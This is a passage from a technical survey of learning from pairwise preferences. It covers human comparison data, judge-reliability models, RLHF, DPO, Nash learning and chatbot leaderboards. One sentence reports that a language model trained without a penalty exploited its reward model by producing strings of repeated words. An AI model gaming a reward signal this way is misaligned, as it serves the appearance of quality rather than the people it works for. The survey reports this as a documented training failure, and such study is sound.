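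Their regret measure suits experiments in which each trial is as costly as a question, such as a medical trial. The Atari agents could play for thousands of steps between questions at little cost, so for them the number of comparisons matters more. In 2020, Yichong Xu and colleagues limited that number directly. According to Abdelkareem and colleagues, one of their algorithms finds a policy within ε of the best with a number of comparisons of order

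h · S² · A / ε²,

ignoring logarithms, where h is the length of a trajectory. For ten states, five actions, ten steps and an ε of 0.1, this is 500,000. The algorithm uses a dueling bandit method to compare actions, and it inherits that method's assumptions, including strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality.

In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) dropped the assumption that utility adds up over steps. In their model, a trajectory's utility is a weighted sum of its d known features, and the link function is logistic. A feature can describe the whole trajectory, for example by recording whether a patient had high toxicity three months in a row. The best policy may therefore depend on earlier events as well as the current state.

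Their algorithm estimates the weights by maximum likelihood and keeps every policy that could still be the best. It then runs the two of these whose expected features differ most in directions where the weights are uncertain. If the learner knows how actions change the state, the bound on regret after T duels grows roughly as κ · d · √T, where κ is again one divided by the smallest slope of the logistic curve. The bound also depends on the limits on the size of the weights and features, but not on the numbers of states and actions.

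If the learner has to discover the effects of actions too, the regret is at most of order

κ · d · √T + h² · √(S · A · d · T) + h^(3/2) · S · √(A · d · T),

ignoring logarithms. Suppose there are ten features, ten states, five actions and ten steps per trajectory, and the weights and features both have a maximum length of 1. After a million duels, the first term is about 50,000, but the other two are about 2.2 million each. Total regret can't exceed 2 million in this case, so the bound tells the learner nothing until about 5 million duels. Most of this cost comes from learning how the world works, which the algorithm can observe directly, and very little from learning what the person wants. The bounds also require features that someone has chosen in advance, so they don't cover a network that learns its own features from a game's screen.

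## How people answer comparisons, and what learners assume

The guarantees for learning from trajectories hold only if people answer comparisons as the learner assumes, but most of the experiments used programs as judges. Other researchers have studied whether people find comparing easier than scoring, what kinds of errors they make, and what they look at when they choose.

### Comparing web pages

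In *Here or There* (2008), Carterette, Bennett and colleagues asked six Microsoft employees to judge web pages for 51 search queries. For some queries, the employees graded each page on a five-point scale from "Bad" to "Perfect". For others, they chose the better of two pages, and in one version they could also call a page "definitely" better. They could not call two pages equal, because the researchers didn't want them to avoid hard decisions.

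The median comparison took 2.9 seconds, and the median grade took 6.3. Comparisons were faster partly because the interface kept the preferred page on the screen for the next comparison, so the employee usually had only one new page to read. Even when a page appeared for the first time, the median comparison took 3.9 seconds.

Comparisons were also more consistent. When one employee preferred page A to page B, another agreed about 76% of the time. When the researchers instead derived preferences from the grades, tossing a coin if two pages had the same grade, agreement was only about 66%. The grades would have done better if people agreed on more than 80% of the tied pairs, but that seems unlikely, since they agreed on only 76% of all pairs, including the easy ones.

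Comparing pages doesn't necessarily take less time than grading them. Grading 15 pages takes about 95 seconds, while comparing all 105 pairs takes about 300. The employees' preferences were transitive in over 99% of sets of three pages, so a sorting algorithm could infer many of the answers. Carterette and colleagues found that about 40 judgments were enough if the algorithm also dropped any page that an employee marked as bad. Those judgments would take about 115 seconds, slightly longer than grading, but would be more consistent.

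### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks, each with 100 Mechanical Turk workers. Workers were randomly assigned either to give a number for every item or to choose the item with the larger number in each pair. The researchers then converted the numbers into choices and counted the errors.

| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
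|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of images | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

The times are medians for the whole task. Images and taglines have no correct answers, so their error rates measure how often workers disagreed with each other.

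Comparing was faster and more accurate in every task, but the times exaggerate its speed advantage because workers who compared seem to have given fewer answers. Rastogi and colleagues, who reused data from six of the tasks, list 500 answers from the tagline task, which had ten taglines and 100 workers. That suggests each worker who compared judged only five pairs, while the others scored all ten taglines. The other tasks' counts follow the same pattern. If so, a single comparison took a little over half as long as a single score for distances and spelling mistakes, and about the same time for ages, piano notes and images. For taglines it took longer, at about 50 seconds against 34.

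Shah and colleagues then checked how well each kind of answer recovered the true values. They repeatedly picked five workers from each group at random, fitted Thurstone's Case V to the comparisons, and fitted a similar model to the scores. For distances, the average squared error was 0.17 with comparisons and 0.33 with scores. For piano notes, it was 0.44 with comparisons and 0.51 with scores. Scores had a lower error only for spelling mistakes, where it was 0.350 against 0.358 with comparisons. That difference is negligible because the results varied far more between samples of workers, and comparisons still gave a better ranking.

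### When scores win

A comparison gives at most one bit of information, while a score can give more. Shah and colleagues proved that, as the number of answers grows, error shrinks at the same rate with both methods, so the better choice depends on how noisy each kind of answer is. In practice, their theorem is too imprecise to show at what noise levels one method becomes better than the other, because its upper and lower limits for comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that asking people to pick the best of several items doesn't change the rate, as long as they see only a few at a time.

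The dividing line is easier to calculate when all the items have similar quality. Suppose the error in one score has a standard deviation of σ. When people compare two items, they perceive the difference with an error of standard deviation s and report only which item seems better. This answer contains 64% as much information as the perceived difference itself. With the same number of answers, comparisons then give better estimates if

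s < 1.13 · σ.

If a person compares two items by silently scoring each, the error s in the comparison is 1.41 · σ, because both scores contain errors. The learner should then ask for the scores, unless seeing the items together reduces this error by at least a fifth. Scores also have an advantage when items differ widely or may all be bad. However, a generous judge may give every item a high score, and this habit does not affect comparisons.

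Shah and colleagues recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers. This advice suits distances between cities but not taglines, which have no known correct answers.

### Models of error

The learner also needs an assumption about how people make errors. The table shows four models of the chance that a person picks the worse option, where g is the gap in utility between the two options.

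| Model | Chance of error | g = 0.1 | g = 1 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Logistic | 1/(1 + e^g) | 48% | 27% | 0.25% |
| Probit | Φ(−0.63 · g) | 48% | 27% | 0.01% |
| Logistic with 10% random answers | 0.9/(1 + e^g) + 0.05 | 48% | 29% | 5% |

The constant model has the same error rate for every comparison, even though close ones are harder, so a learner that uses it can't infer the size of a gap from the number of errors. In the logistic and probit models, errors are more likely on close comparisons, but careless mistakes on easy ones have almost no probability, especially in the probit. Christiano and colleagues fix this by assuming that 10% of answers are random, but they assume the same rate for every judge.

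Carterette and colleagues' results support a mixture of the two kinds of error. When one employee definitely preferred a page, another employee preferred the same page 81% to 87% of the time, compared with about 72% for ordinary preferences. Disagreement is less common when the gap is wide, as the logistic model predicts. But even when the first employee's preference was definite, 13% to 18% of the answers favored the other page. Some of these were probably not mistakes, since many of the queries were vague and the employees may have interpreted them differently.

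None of the four models allows for errors that consistently favour one side. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) addresses such biases, including a tendency to choose the item in a particular position on the screen. If people choose the left item 60% of the time when two items are equally good, and one item is always on the left, a Bradley–Terry fit will estimate that item's utility as 0.41 higher. Randomly assigning the items to sides turns this bias into noise that favours neither item.

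### Ties and skipped questions

Learners usually count "equal" as half a win for each option and discard "can't tell". The choice between counting half-wins and discarding matters when there are many such answers. Suppose 12 people prefer option a, 8 prefer option b, and 80 call them equal. Counting half-wins gives option a 52% of the points and a lead of 0.08 in utility. Discarding the ties gives it 60% and a lead of 0.41.

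The model that R. R. Davidson published in 1970 includes ties directly. For options with strengths π(i) and π(j), the chance of a tie is

ν · √(π(i) · π(j)) / (π(i) + π(j) + ν · √(π(i) · π(j))),

where the learner estimates ν from the data. If ν is 1, equally strong options tie a third of the time. With strengths of 9 and 1, they tie 23% of the time, the stronger option wins 69%, and the weaker wins 8%. An unusually large number of ties is then evidence that two options are close.

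A person who answers "can't tell" may not understand a clip, or may prefer one car for its comfort and the other for its economy. Treating these answers as ties would wrongly imply that the options have equal utility. Discarding them is safer, but if people give them mostly on the hardest questions, the remaining answers make people look more consistent than they are.

### Estimating each judge's reliability

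Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, extended the Bradley–Terry model to judges of different quality. In their model, Crowd-BT, judge k has a reliability η(k) between 0 and 1. The chance that this judge prefers i to j is

η(k) · P(i,j) + (1 − η(k)) · P(j,i),

where P is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability. A judge with a reliability of 1 follows the ordinary model. A judge with a reliability of 1/2 answers at random, so their answers have no effect on the ranking. If the reliability is 0, the judge tends to give the opposite of the right answer, and the learner reverses their answers. Assuming that everyone gives 10% random answers is the same as setting every reliability to 0.95.

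The learner alternates between estimating the utilities and estimating the reliabilities. This can settle on a poor solution, so Chen and colleagues recommend setting every judge's reliability to 1 at the start, on the assumption that most judges are good.

A test of Crowd-BT used 491 texts with known reading levels from grade 1 to grade 12. On a crowdsourcing site, 624 people in the United States and Canada chose the harder of two passages, giving 12,728 answers. With the best setting for each model, Crowd-BT correctly ordered 69.8% of the pairs with different grades, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The improvement was small, probably because most of the judges were reliable and each gave only about 20 answers, too few to measure anyone's reliability precisely.

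Choosing which questions to ask made a larger difference. The algorithm picks a pair and a judge together, and it sometimes tests the judge by asking about a pair whose order is already clear. It needed about 450 answers to reach 90% of the best accuracy, while random selection needed 2,150.

### Mistaking a minority for bad judges

Suppose 100 people compare a mild, a medium and a hot curry. Seventy always prefer the milder of two curries, and thirty always prefer the hotter. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts that the mild curry will beat the hot one 76% of the time, which is fairly close to the true 70%.

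Crowd-BT can fit these answers almost perfectly by giving the majority a reliability of 1 and the minority a reliability of 0. It then reverses the minority's answers, so thirty people who prefer hot curry count as thirty more votes for mild curry. A company relying on this ranking might conclude that nobody wants hot curry.

The opposite solution, in which the minority is right and the majority is always wrong, fits equally well. The learner settles on the majority's taste only because its starting values treat every judge as reliable. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, where the average judge was right only a third of the time, Crowd-BT ordered 11% of the pairs correctly, compared with 17% for the ordinary model. When the researchers set the starting reliabilities by testing each judge on five pairs with known answers, accuracy rose to 90%. Such a test works for reading levels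 but not for preferences about curry, which have no correct answer. For questions of taste, it would be better to estimate separate utilities for different groups of people.

### Simulated judges with human flaws

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues with less than perfect simulated judges. One judge's answers have logistic noise, and another gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. A third skips a question if neither segment earns enough reward, while a fourth answers "equal" if the two totals are close. The last has a short memory and scores a segment of H steps as

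Σ γ^(H−t) · r(t),

where r(t) is the reward at step t and γ is 0.9. In a 50-step segment, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight.

Both methods usually did well when the answers were correct, but often did badly with wrong answers. Lee and colleagues presented these results as charts. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) gives figures for PEBBLE with the same kinds of judges. In this table, 1 means that the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward:

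| Judge | Two-legged robot, 1,000 questions | Four-legged robot, 2,000 questions | Pressing a button, 20,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| 10% wrong answers | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Logistic noise | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Short memory | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Skips questions | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Answers "equal" | 0.88 | 1.1 | 0.77 |

The standard deviations are between 0.13 and 0.26, so most of the small differences mean little. But wrong answers reduced the four-legged robot's performance by about 40%. Short memory did much less harm, perhaps because a walking robot does roughly the same thing throughout a clip.

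Lee and colleagues found that letting the judge answer "equal" or skip questions could work better than perfect answers on the four-legged robot. A judge who must always pick a winner does so even when two segments are nearly identical, and the reward model may then exaggerate trivial differences.

Allowing for random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, helped only slightly. The 2024 method also trains the reward model to predict what happens after each action. With 500 questions, one version raised the four-legged robot's score from 0.56 to 1.1 when the judge made no errors, but only from 0.48 to 0.64 when 10% of the answers were wrong. *RIME* (2024) uses similar simulated judges to test a method meant to filter out wrong answers during training.

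These programs' mistakes are independent of each other, which may make them easier to correct than human mistakes. The contractors who judged Pong, for example, consistently rewarded hitting the ball, and no filter designed to catch isolated errors would detect that pattern.

### Judging decisions as well as rewards

Most neural reward models assume that people prefer the segment with the higher total reward. In 2022, Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed that people also consider whether the agent made good decisions. They measured this by a segment's regret, which is how much worse its actions were than the best ones available. If actions have predictable effects,

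regret = V(start) − (total reward in the segment + V(end)),

where V is the highest total reward the agent could still earn from a state. The chance of preferring segment 1 to segment 2 is then the logistic function of regret(2) − regret(1).

Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination, where it will earn 50 points, and it loses 1 point for each step. In one clip, the van drives three steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives three steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so the usual model predicts people will choose each one half the time. But V is 45 at the start, 48 at the end of the first clip and 42 at the end of the second. The regret is therefore 0 for the first clip and 6 for the second, so the regret model predicts people will choose the first 99.8% of the time.

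Knox and colleagues taught people the rules of a simple driving task and asked them to compare short routes. The regret model predicted their choices better than a model that adds up the rewards along each route, and the rewards learned with it led to better driving. This is good evidence that people don't just add up rewards, at least in a small task they understand well. In a harder task, they may not know what the best action was. The regret model is harder to use, because the learner has to work out the best behaviour for each reward function it considers.

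In 2025, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried instead to get people to answer the way the learner assumes. They showed people the quantities a preference model uses, trained them to follow a particular model, or changed the wording of the question. All three approaches had significant effects. Changing the wording is the easiest to use in practice, since showing people the total reward or regret requires already knowing the reward function. Training could still help if people practise on a task with a known reward and then make comparisons in a different task.

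### Response times

People usually take longer to choose between options they like about equally, so the time they take can show how strong a preference is. Psychologists often describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. Let a be the distance to each threshold and v the average speed at which the evidence moves towards the better option. This speed is proportional to the gap in utility. With a standard amount of noise,

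chance of choosing the better option = 1/(1 + e^(−2av)), and

average decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av),

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 towards 1 as av increases from zero. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a utility gap of 2av.

If a choice between equally good options takes 4 seconds on average, a choice with a utility gap of 5 takes 1.6 seconds, and one with a gap of 6 takes 1.3. Both gaps lie on the flat part of the logistic curve, so they are hard to tell apart from choices alone. Doing so would take roughly 1,000 choices without response times and about 50 with them, if the model is exactly right and the learner knows a.

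In 2024, Shen Li and colleagues used this idea in a bandit algorithm. They count each choice as +1 or −1 and divide the average choice by the average decision time. In the model, this ratio equals v/a, so it is proportional to the utility gap even when the choices are nearly unanimous. In simulations based on three datasets of human choices, adding response times made learning considerably faster. The gain was largest for easy questions, which tend not to be selected by rules such as information gain when those rules use choices alone.

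The recorded time also includes reading the question and pressing a button, and some people are more cautious than others. A distracted person may look undecided. The method therefore works best for quick choices between simple options, such as two snacks. When people compare two long texts, they probably spend most of the time reading.

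## What language-model training took over, 2019 to 2026

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It is already a policy in the reinforcement learning sense, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Researchers at OpenAI therefore needed to make fairly few changes to the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues to train language models. This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

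### From video clips to written answers

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the language model GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise texts. Judges read a prompt (the text the model responds to) and picked the best of four answers. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance of picking answer b is

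e^r(b) / Σ e^r(i),

where the sum runs over the four answers. This is Luce's choice rule. Ziegler and colleagues showed four answers so that judges could read the prompt once and use it for several comparisons. They had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but two good judges often used the scale differently, and the ratings drifted as the model changed.

Whole answers took the place of trajectory segments, and the model received one reward at the end of each answer. To keep it from exploiting the reward model, the researchers had it maximise the average of

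r(x,y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lowers the reward for answers that the model strongly favours but the original would rarely have given. Without it, the model produced strings of repeated words.

About 5,000 judgments were enough for the story tasks, where judges preferred the trained model's output over the original model's 86% to 88% of the time. Summarization went less well, because even after 60,000 judgments the model mostly copied whole sentences. Judges still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. The judges may have treated copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate.

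Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, switched to pairs of summaries and supervised the judges more closely. They trained the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss that RankNet had used, and credit the earlier work on learning to rank search results. With about 65,000 comparisons, they trained a model whose summaries judges preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. When a larger model was trained on the comparisons, the greater length of its summaries explained about a third of its advantage over imitation.

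Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to general requests from OpenAI's customers. Their contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. Nine answers give 36 pairs, which are far from independent because each answer appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example solved the problem. The resulting models were called InstructGPT, and judges preferred the answers of one with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

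### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They started from a known result about the penalised reward. The policy that maximises it is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often, the first has a reward 1 point higher, and β is 0.5. The best policy then chooses the first answer e² times as often, or 88% of the time.

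Solving this equation for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, substituting the remaining terms into the usual loss gives

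−log σ(β · log(π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)) − β · log(π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x))).

This loss contains only the language model and its original version, so ordinary training on the comparisons is enough. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, the difference in implied reward is 0.1 · ln 4, or 0.14, which corresponds to a preference probability of only 53%. To reach 73%, the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has to grow by a factor of about 22,000 from its original value. Small changes per token can add up to this in a long answer, because its probability is a product of hundreds of token probabilities.

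Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) made preference training much simpler and worked about as well as reinforcement learning in the original tests, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters. With the language model GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for reinforcement learning. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

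DPO still assumes the Bradley–Terry model, so it has no finite best fit when one response in a pair wins every comparison, as happens when each pair has a single label. Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the penalty then becomes ineffective, and proposed a loss with a fixed target for the gap. Basic DPO also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas dueling bandits collect new ones as they learn.

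### Choosing which answers to compare

Most developers dropped active query selection, at first for practical reasons. Ziegler and colleagues had collected judgments while the model was training, and judges preferred its summaries to those of a model trained on a fixed dataset of judgments about 65% of the time. But a bug in any part of the system stopped the whole system, and the reward model had often learned from a careless judge's answers before the supplier of the judges noticed the problem. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting judgments in large batches, and Stiennon and colleagues then did so. Learners can also choose the questions for a batch, but Christiano and colleagues had found that choosing by disagreement sometimes did worse than choosing at random.

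*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) treats each prompt as the context of a contextual dueling bandit. Its theoretical algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that every inferior answer has a reward at least Δ below the best. The algorithm collects a judgment only when the outcome of the comparison is uncertain enough, and it needs on the order of d²/Δ² judgments, however many prompts arrive. With ten features and a Δ of 0.1, that is about 10,000 judgments, ignoring constants and logarithms.

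The practical version works with DPO, and the theorem doesn't cover it. When the language model's implied rewards for two answers differ by less than 1.5, so that it gives neither answer more than an 82% chance of winning, the method uses the real label. Otherwise it trains on the model's own prediction, much as SURF did for robots. Ji and colleagues tested this with an existing set of 62,000 comparisons. The scores are averages over six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning:

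| Method | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, all the data | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Active queries with predicted labels | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| Active queries without predicted labels | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |

Active queries seem to halve the number of labels, but stopping ordinary DPO early saved almost as many and lowered the score by only 0.06 points. Choosing the questions brought no benefit without the predicted labels. The full method did worse than DPO on three of the six benchmarks, and its lead came entirely from a large gain on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On the other five, its average was 0.3 points lower than DPO's. These benchmarks don't measure whether people prefer the answers, so the experiment is weak evidence for active queries.

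Vikranth Dwaracherla and colleagues got more encouraging results in 2024 with a form of double Thompson sampling. Their reward model estimated its uncertainty, and the learner chose pairs of answers by sampling from the reward functions that were still plausible. It matched the performance of simpler methods with far fewer comparisons, though a simulator supplied the preferences.

### One judge per comparison

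Models of judge reliability such as Crowd-BT also largely disappeared, but quality control continued. For Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, the data company Scale AI mixed in questions on which trusted judges had agreed, estimated each worker's reliability, and removed those who did badly. Ouyang and colleagues gave applicants a screening test, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. To save money, they collected only one contractor's judgment for most comparisons, so the answers gave little basis for estimating any contractor's reliability.

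There is a reasonable statistical argument for collecting only one judgment per pair. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and they made independent mistakes at the same rate, each would be right about 84% of the time. At that accuracy, three judgments of one pair give about 0.7 bits of information, while single judgments of three different pairs give about 1.1. The money is therefore better spent on new pairs than on repeated judgments, unless the contractors disagree because they want different things.

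Ouyang and colleagues also divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the groups they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6% accuracy. The groups evidently judged similarly, though all had passed the same selection process.

Later methods have mostly allowed for errors without identifying who makes them. In 2024, for example, Sayak Ray Chowdhury and colleagues adapted DPO to data in which a known share of labels, the same for every judge, is reversed. Crowd-BT's estimates for individual judges had improved accuracy only slightly, so there was no strong reason to bring them back for carefully selected contractors.

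### Pooling people who want different things

The InstructGPT contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. They followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers and judged answers to prompts from the company's customers, whose waiting list had begun with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this, and wrote that no system can match everyone's preferences at once and that the average judge's preference may be the wrong target when a text mainly affects a minority.

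A single reward model has to combine all the judges' preferences. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan and colleagues studied preferences that depend on "hidden context", which is anything the learner can't see, such as who is judging or which goal that person has in mind. They showed that ordinary preference learning then ranks responses by Borda score, and that this ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility.

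Suppose people ask a chatbot about a common medicine. Answer A is short, and answer B adds a warning that matters only to people with a certain illness. A is better by 1 point of utility for the 80% without the illness, and B is better by 10 points for the other 20%. On average B is better by 1.2 points, but under the logistic model 58% of judgments favour A. The reward model therefore gives A the higher score, and the chatbot learns to leave out the warning. More comparisons from the same population would only make this result more certain.

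Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed learning a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide distribution suggests that judges disagree, and a cautious developer can avoid answers that some of them would rate very low. Chatbots trained this way on data that mixed judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness were harder to trick into giving harmful answers. In 2025, Daniel Halpern and colleagues suggested keeping several reward models, chosen so that the share of models that score one answer above another matches the share of people who prefer it. With either method, a developer can see that people disagree, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give the minority.

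### Training for the von Neumann winner

Others gave up the utility altogether. Link functions rule out cycles in people's preferences, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes as a decisive disadvantage. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos and colleagues instead trained a preference model that takes two answers and predicts which one a person would choose. They looked for the von Neumann winner among policies but kept the penalty for moving away from the original model, which changes the solution somewhat.

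A language model trained only to beat its current self can cycle, like the two bandit algorithms of Dudík and colleagues. Averaging over all its versions would help, but storing thousands of versions of a large language model is impractical. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, therefore trains against an opponent partway between the current model and the original:

opponent(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−m) · π_ref(y)^m.

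The number m, between 0 and 1, sets how close the opponent is to the original. The next version of the model is

new π(y) ∝ opponent(y) · e^(η · P(y beats opponent)),

where η is the step size. The pull towards the original model damps the cycle, so the last version approaches the solution and no averaging is necessary. Munos and colleagues proved this for a simplified setting in which the algorithm stores a separate probability for every answer. They tested an approximate version for neural networks on summaries of Reddit posts.

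Self-play methods from 2024 made the idea easier to use. Gokul Swamy and colleagues had a single policy generate several attempts and rewarded each one by the share of the others it beat. Yue Wu and colleagues used a similar win rate to train a 7-billion-parameter language model over several rounds. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard test, adjusted for answer length, rose from about 17% to 28.5%. But the judge was another language model, and new answers in every round can also improve a model that learns from Bradley–Terry rewards, so most of this gain could have causes other than aiming at a different winner.

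*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that simple self-play converges but can be unstable. It proposes solving a series of easier games, each of which keeps the model close to its previous solution. There is still no good evidence that cycles are common enough among written answers to justify the extra work. A preference model also needs a prediction for each pair of answers, so comparing eight answers with each other takes 28 predictions, while a reward model needs only eight scores.

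### How much a single utility can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), asked how far each method can fall short of the highest possible average utility when users differ. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. Each user follows a Bradley–Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1 and a link function of slope s:

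P(a,b) = σ(s · (u(a) − u(b))).

Nash learning has a distortion of about s/2 when the slope s is large, and no method that learns only from comparisons can guarantee less. At a slope of 10, users may get only about a fifth of the utility they could have had. RLHF does worse even when the policy can move any distance from the original model, and exponentially worse when that distance is limited. RLHF's distortion can be unlimited if the compared pairs are not independent draws from one distribution.

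These are worst cases, so they don't show that RLHF does badly with typical users. Nash learning doesn't solve the problem of the missing warning either. There are only two answers and A wins 58% of the time, so A is also the von Neumann winner. Comparisons don't show that the warning matters ten times as much to the people who need it. The clearest practical advantage of Nash learning is that its target, unlike a Bradley–Terry ranking, doesn't depend on how often each pair of answers appears in the data. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies the same question for separate groups of users.

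Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, defend the usual Bradley–Terry model. They prove how fast a neural reward model approaches the true rewards as the number of comparisons grows, if Bradley–Terry holds. They also argue that a reward model doesn't need the true utilities, only scores that put the answers in the right order. An ordinary classifier that predicts from a single answer whether that answer won its comparison can provide such scores too. In effect, it estimates each answer's Borda score. Sun and Shen compare these approaches in more than 12,000 experimental setups, with six language models and two datasets.

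The right order is enough for a system that generates several answers and shows the one with the highest score, but reinforcement learning with a penalty also depends on the size of the gaps in reward. In the earlier example with two answers and a β of 0.5, doubling the gap from 1 to 2 leaves the order unchanged but raises the share of the better answer from 88% to 98%. The defence also depends on there being one right order, which the critics doubt.

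### The Bradley–Terry model in 2026

So far, the criticism has not displaced the Bradley–Terry model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as the standard reward model, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still bases its account of reward models on the same loss. The latter adds that the model is only a local approximation to a complicated process, and that the zero point of the rewards is arbitrary for each prompt, so a reward of 3 for a poem and 2 for a program doesn't mean that the poem is better.

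The source of the labels has changed more than the formula has. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a preference label may come from a non-expert judge, an expert, another AI model or a program that checks whether a task was completed.

Some researchers are also returning to more general models of judgment. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) models each answer's quality as a probability distribution, much as Thurstone did in 1927, and shows that the Bradley–Terry model follows from this under particular assumptions.

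### Ranking chatbots by votes

Developers also use comparisons to rank finished models. On the website Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and publish the results on a scale like Elo's. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) credits the site with collecting varied prompts from real users, but warns that developers may tune their models to the formats and topics that are popular there. In 2024, the operators added the length and formatting of answers to the Bradley–Terry model to separate the effect of style from that of content.

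*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, publishing the best of ten versions raised the score by about 100 points, which rates a model as if it won 64% of votes against an equally good one.

Luck in the voting cannot explain most of an increase this large. If each version gets 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of its score is about 6 points, and the luckiest of ten identical versions would gain only about 10. The versions must differ in how much voters like them. Choosing the most popular one is normal product development, but a company that can run ten private tests has an advantage over one that gets a single attempt, and the published score doesn't represent a typical version.

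The operators disputed parts of the paper, replying that all developers could submit models for testing and that it wasn't unfair if some chose to submit more than others. They had already criticised Meta in April 2025 for not making clear that its high score belonged to a version of Llama 4 customised to please voters, and said they would change their rules.

A few votes can also decide which model ranks first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, moved one version of GPT-4 above another into first place. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model. As with Elo ratings, such a loss affects a Bradley–Terry fit more than a loss to an equal does. However, the two versions of GPT-4 must have been almost tied for two votes to matter, so the result is a good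 reason to ignore tiny leads but not to distrust large ones.
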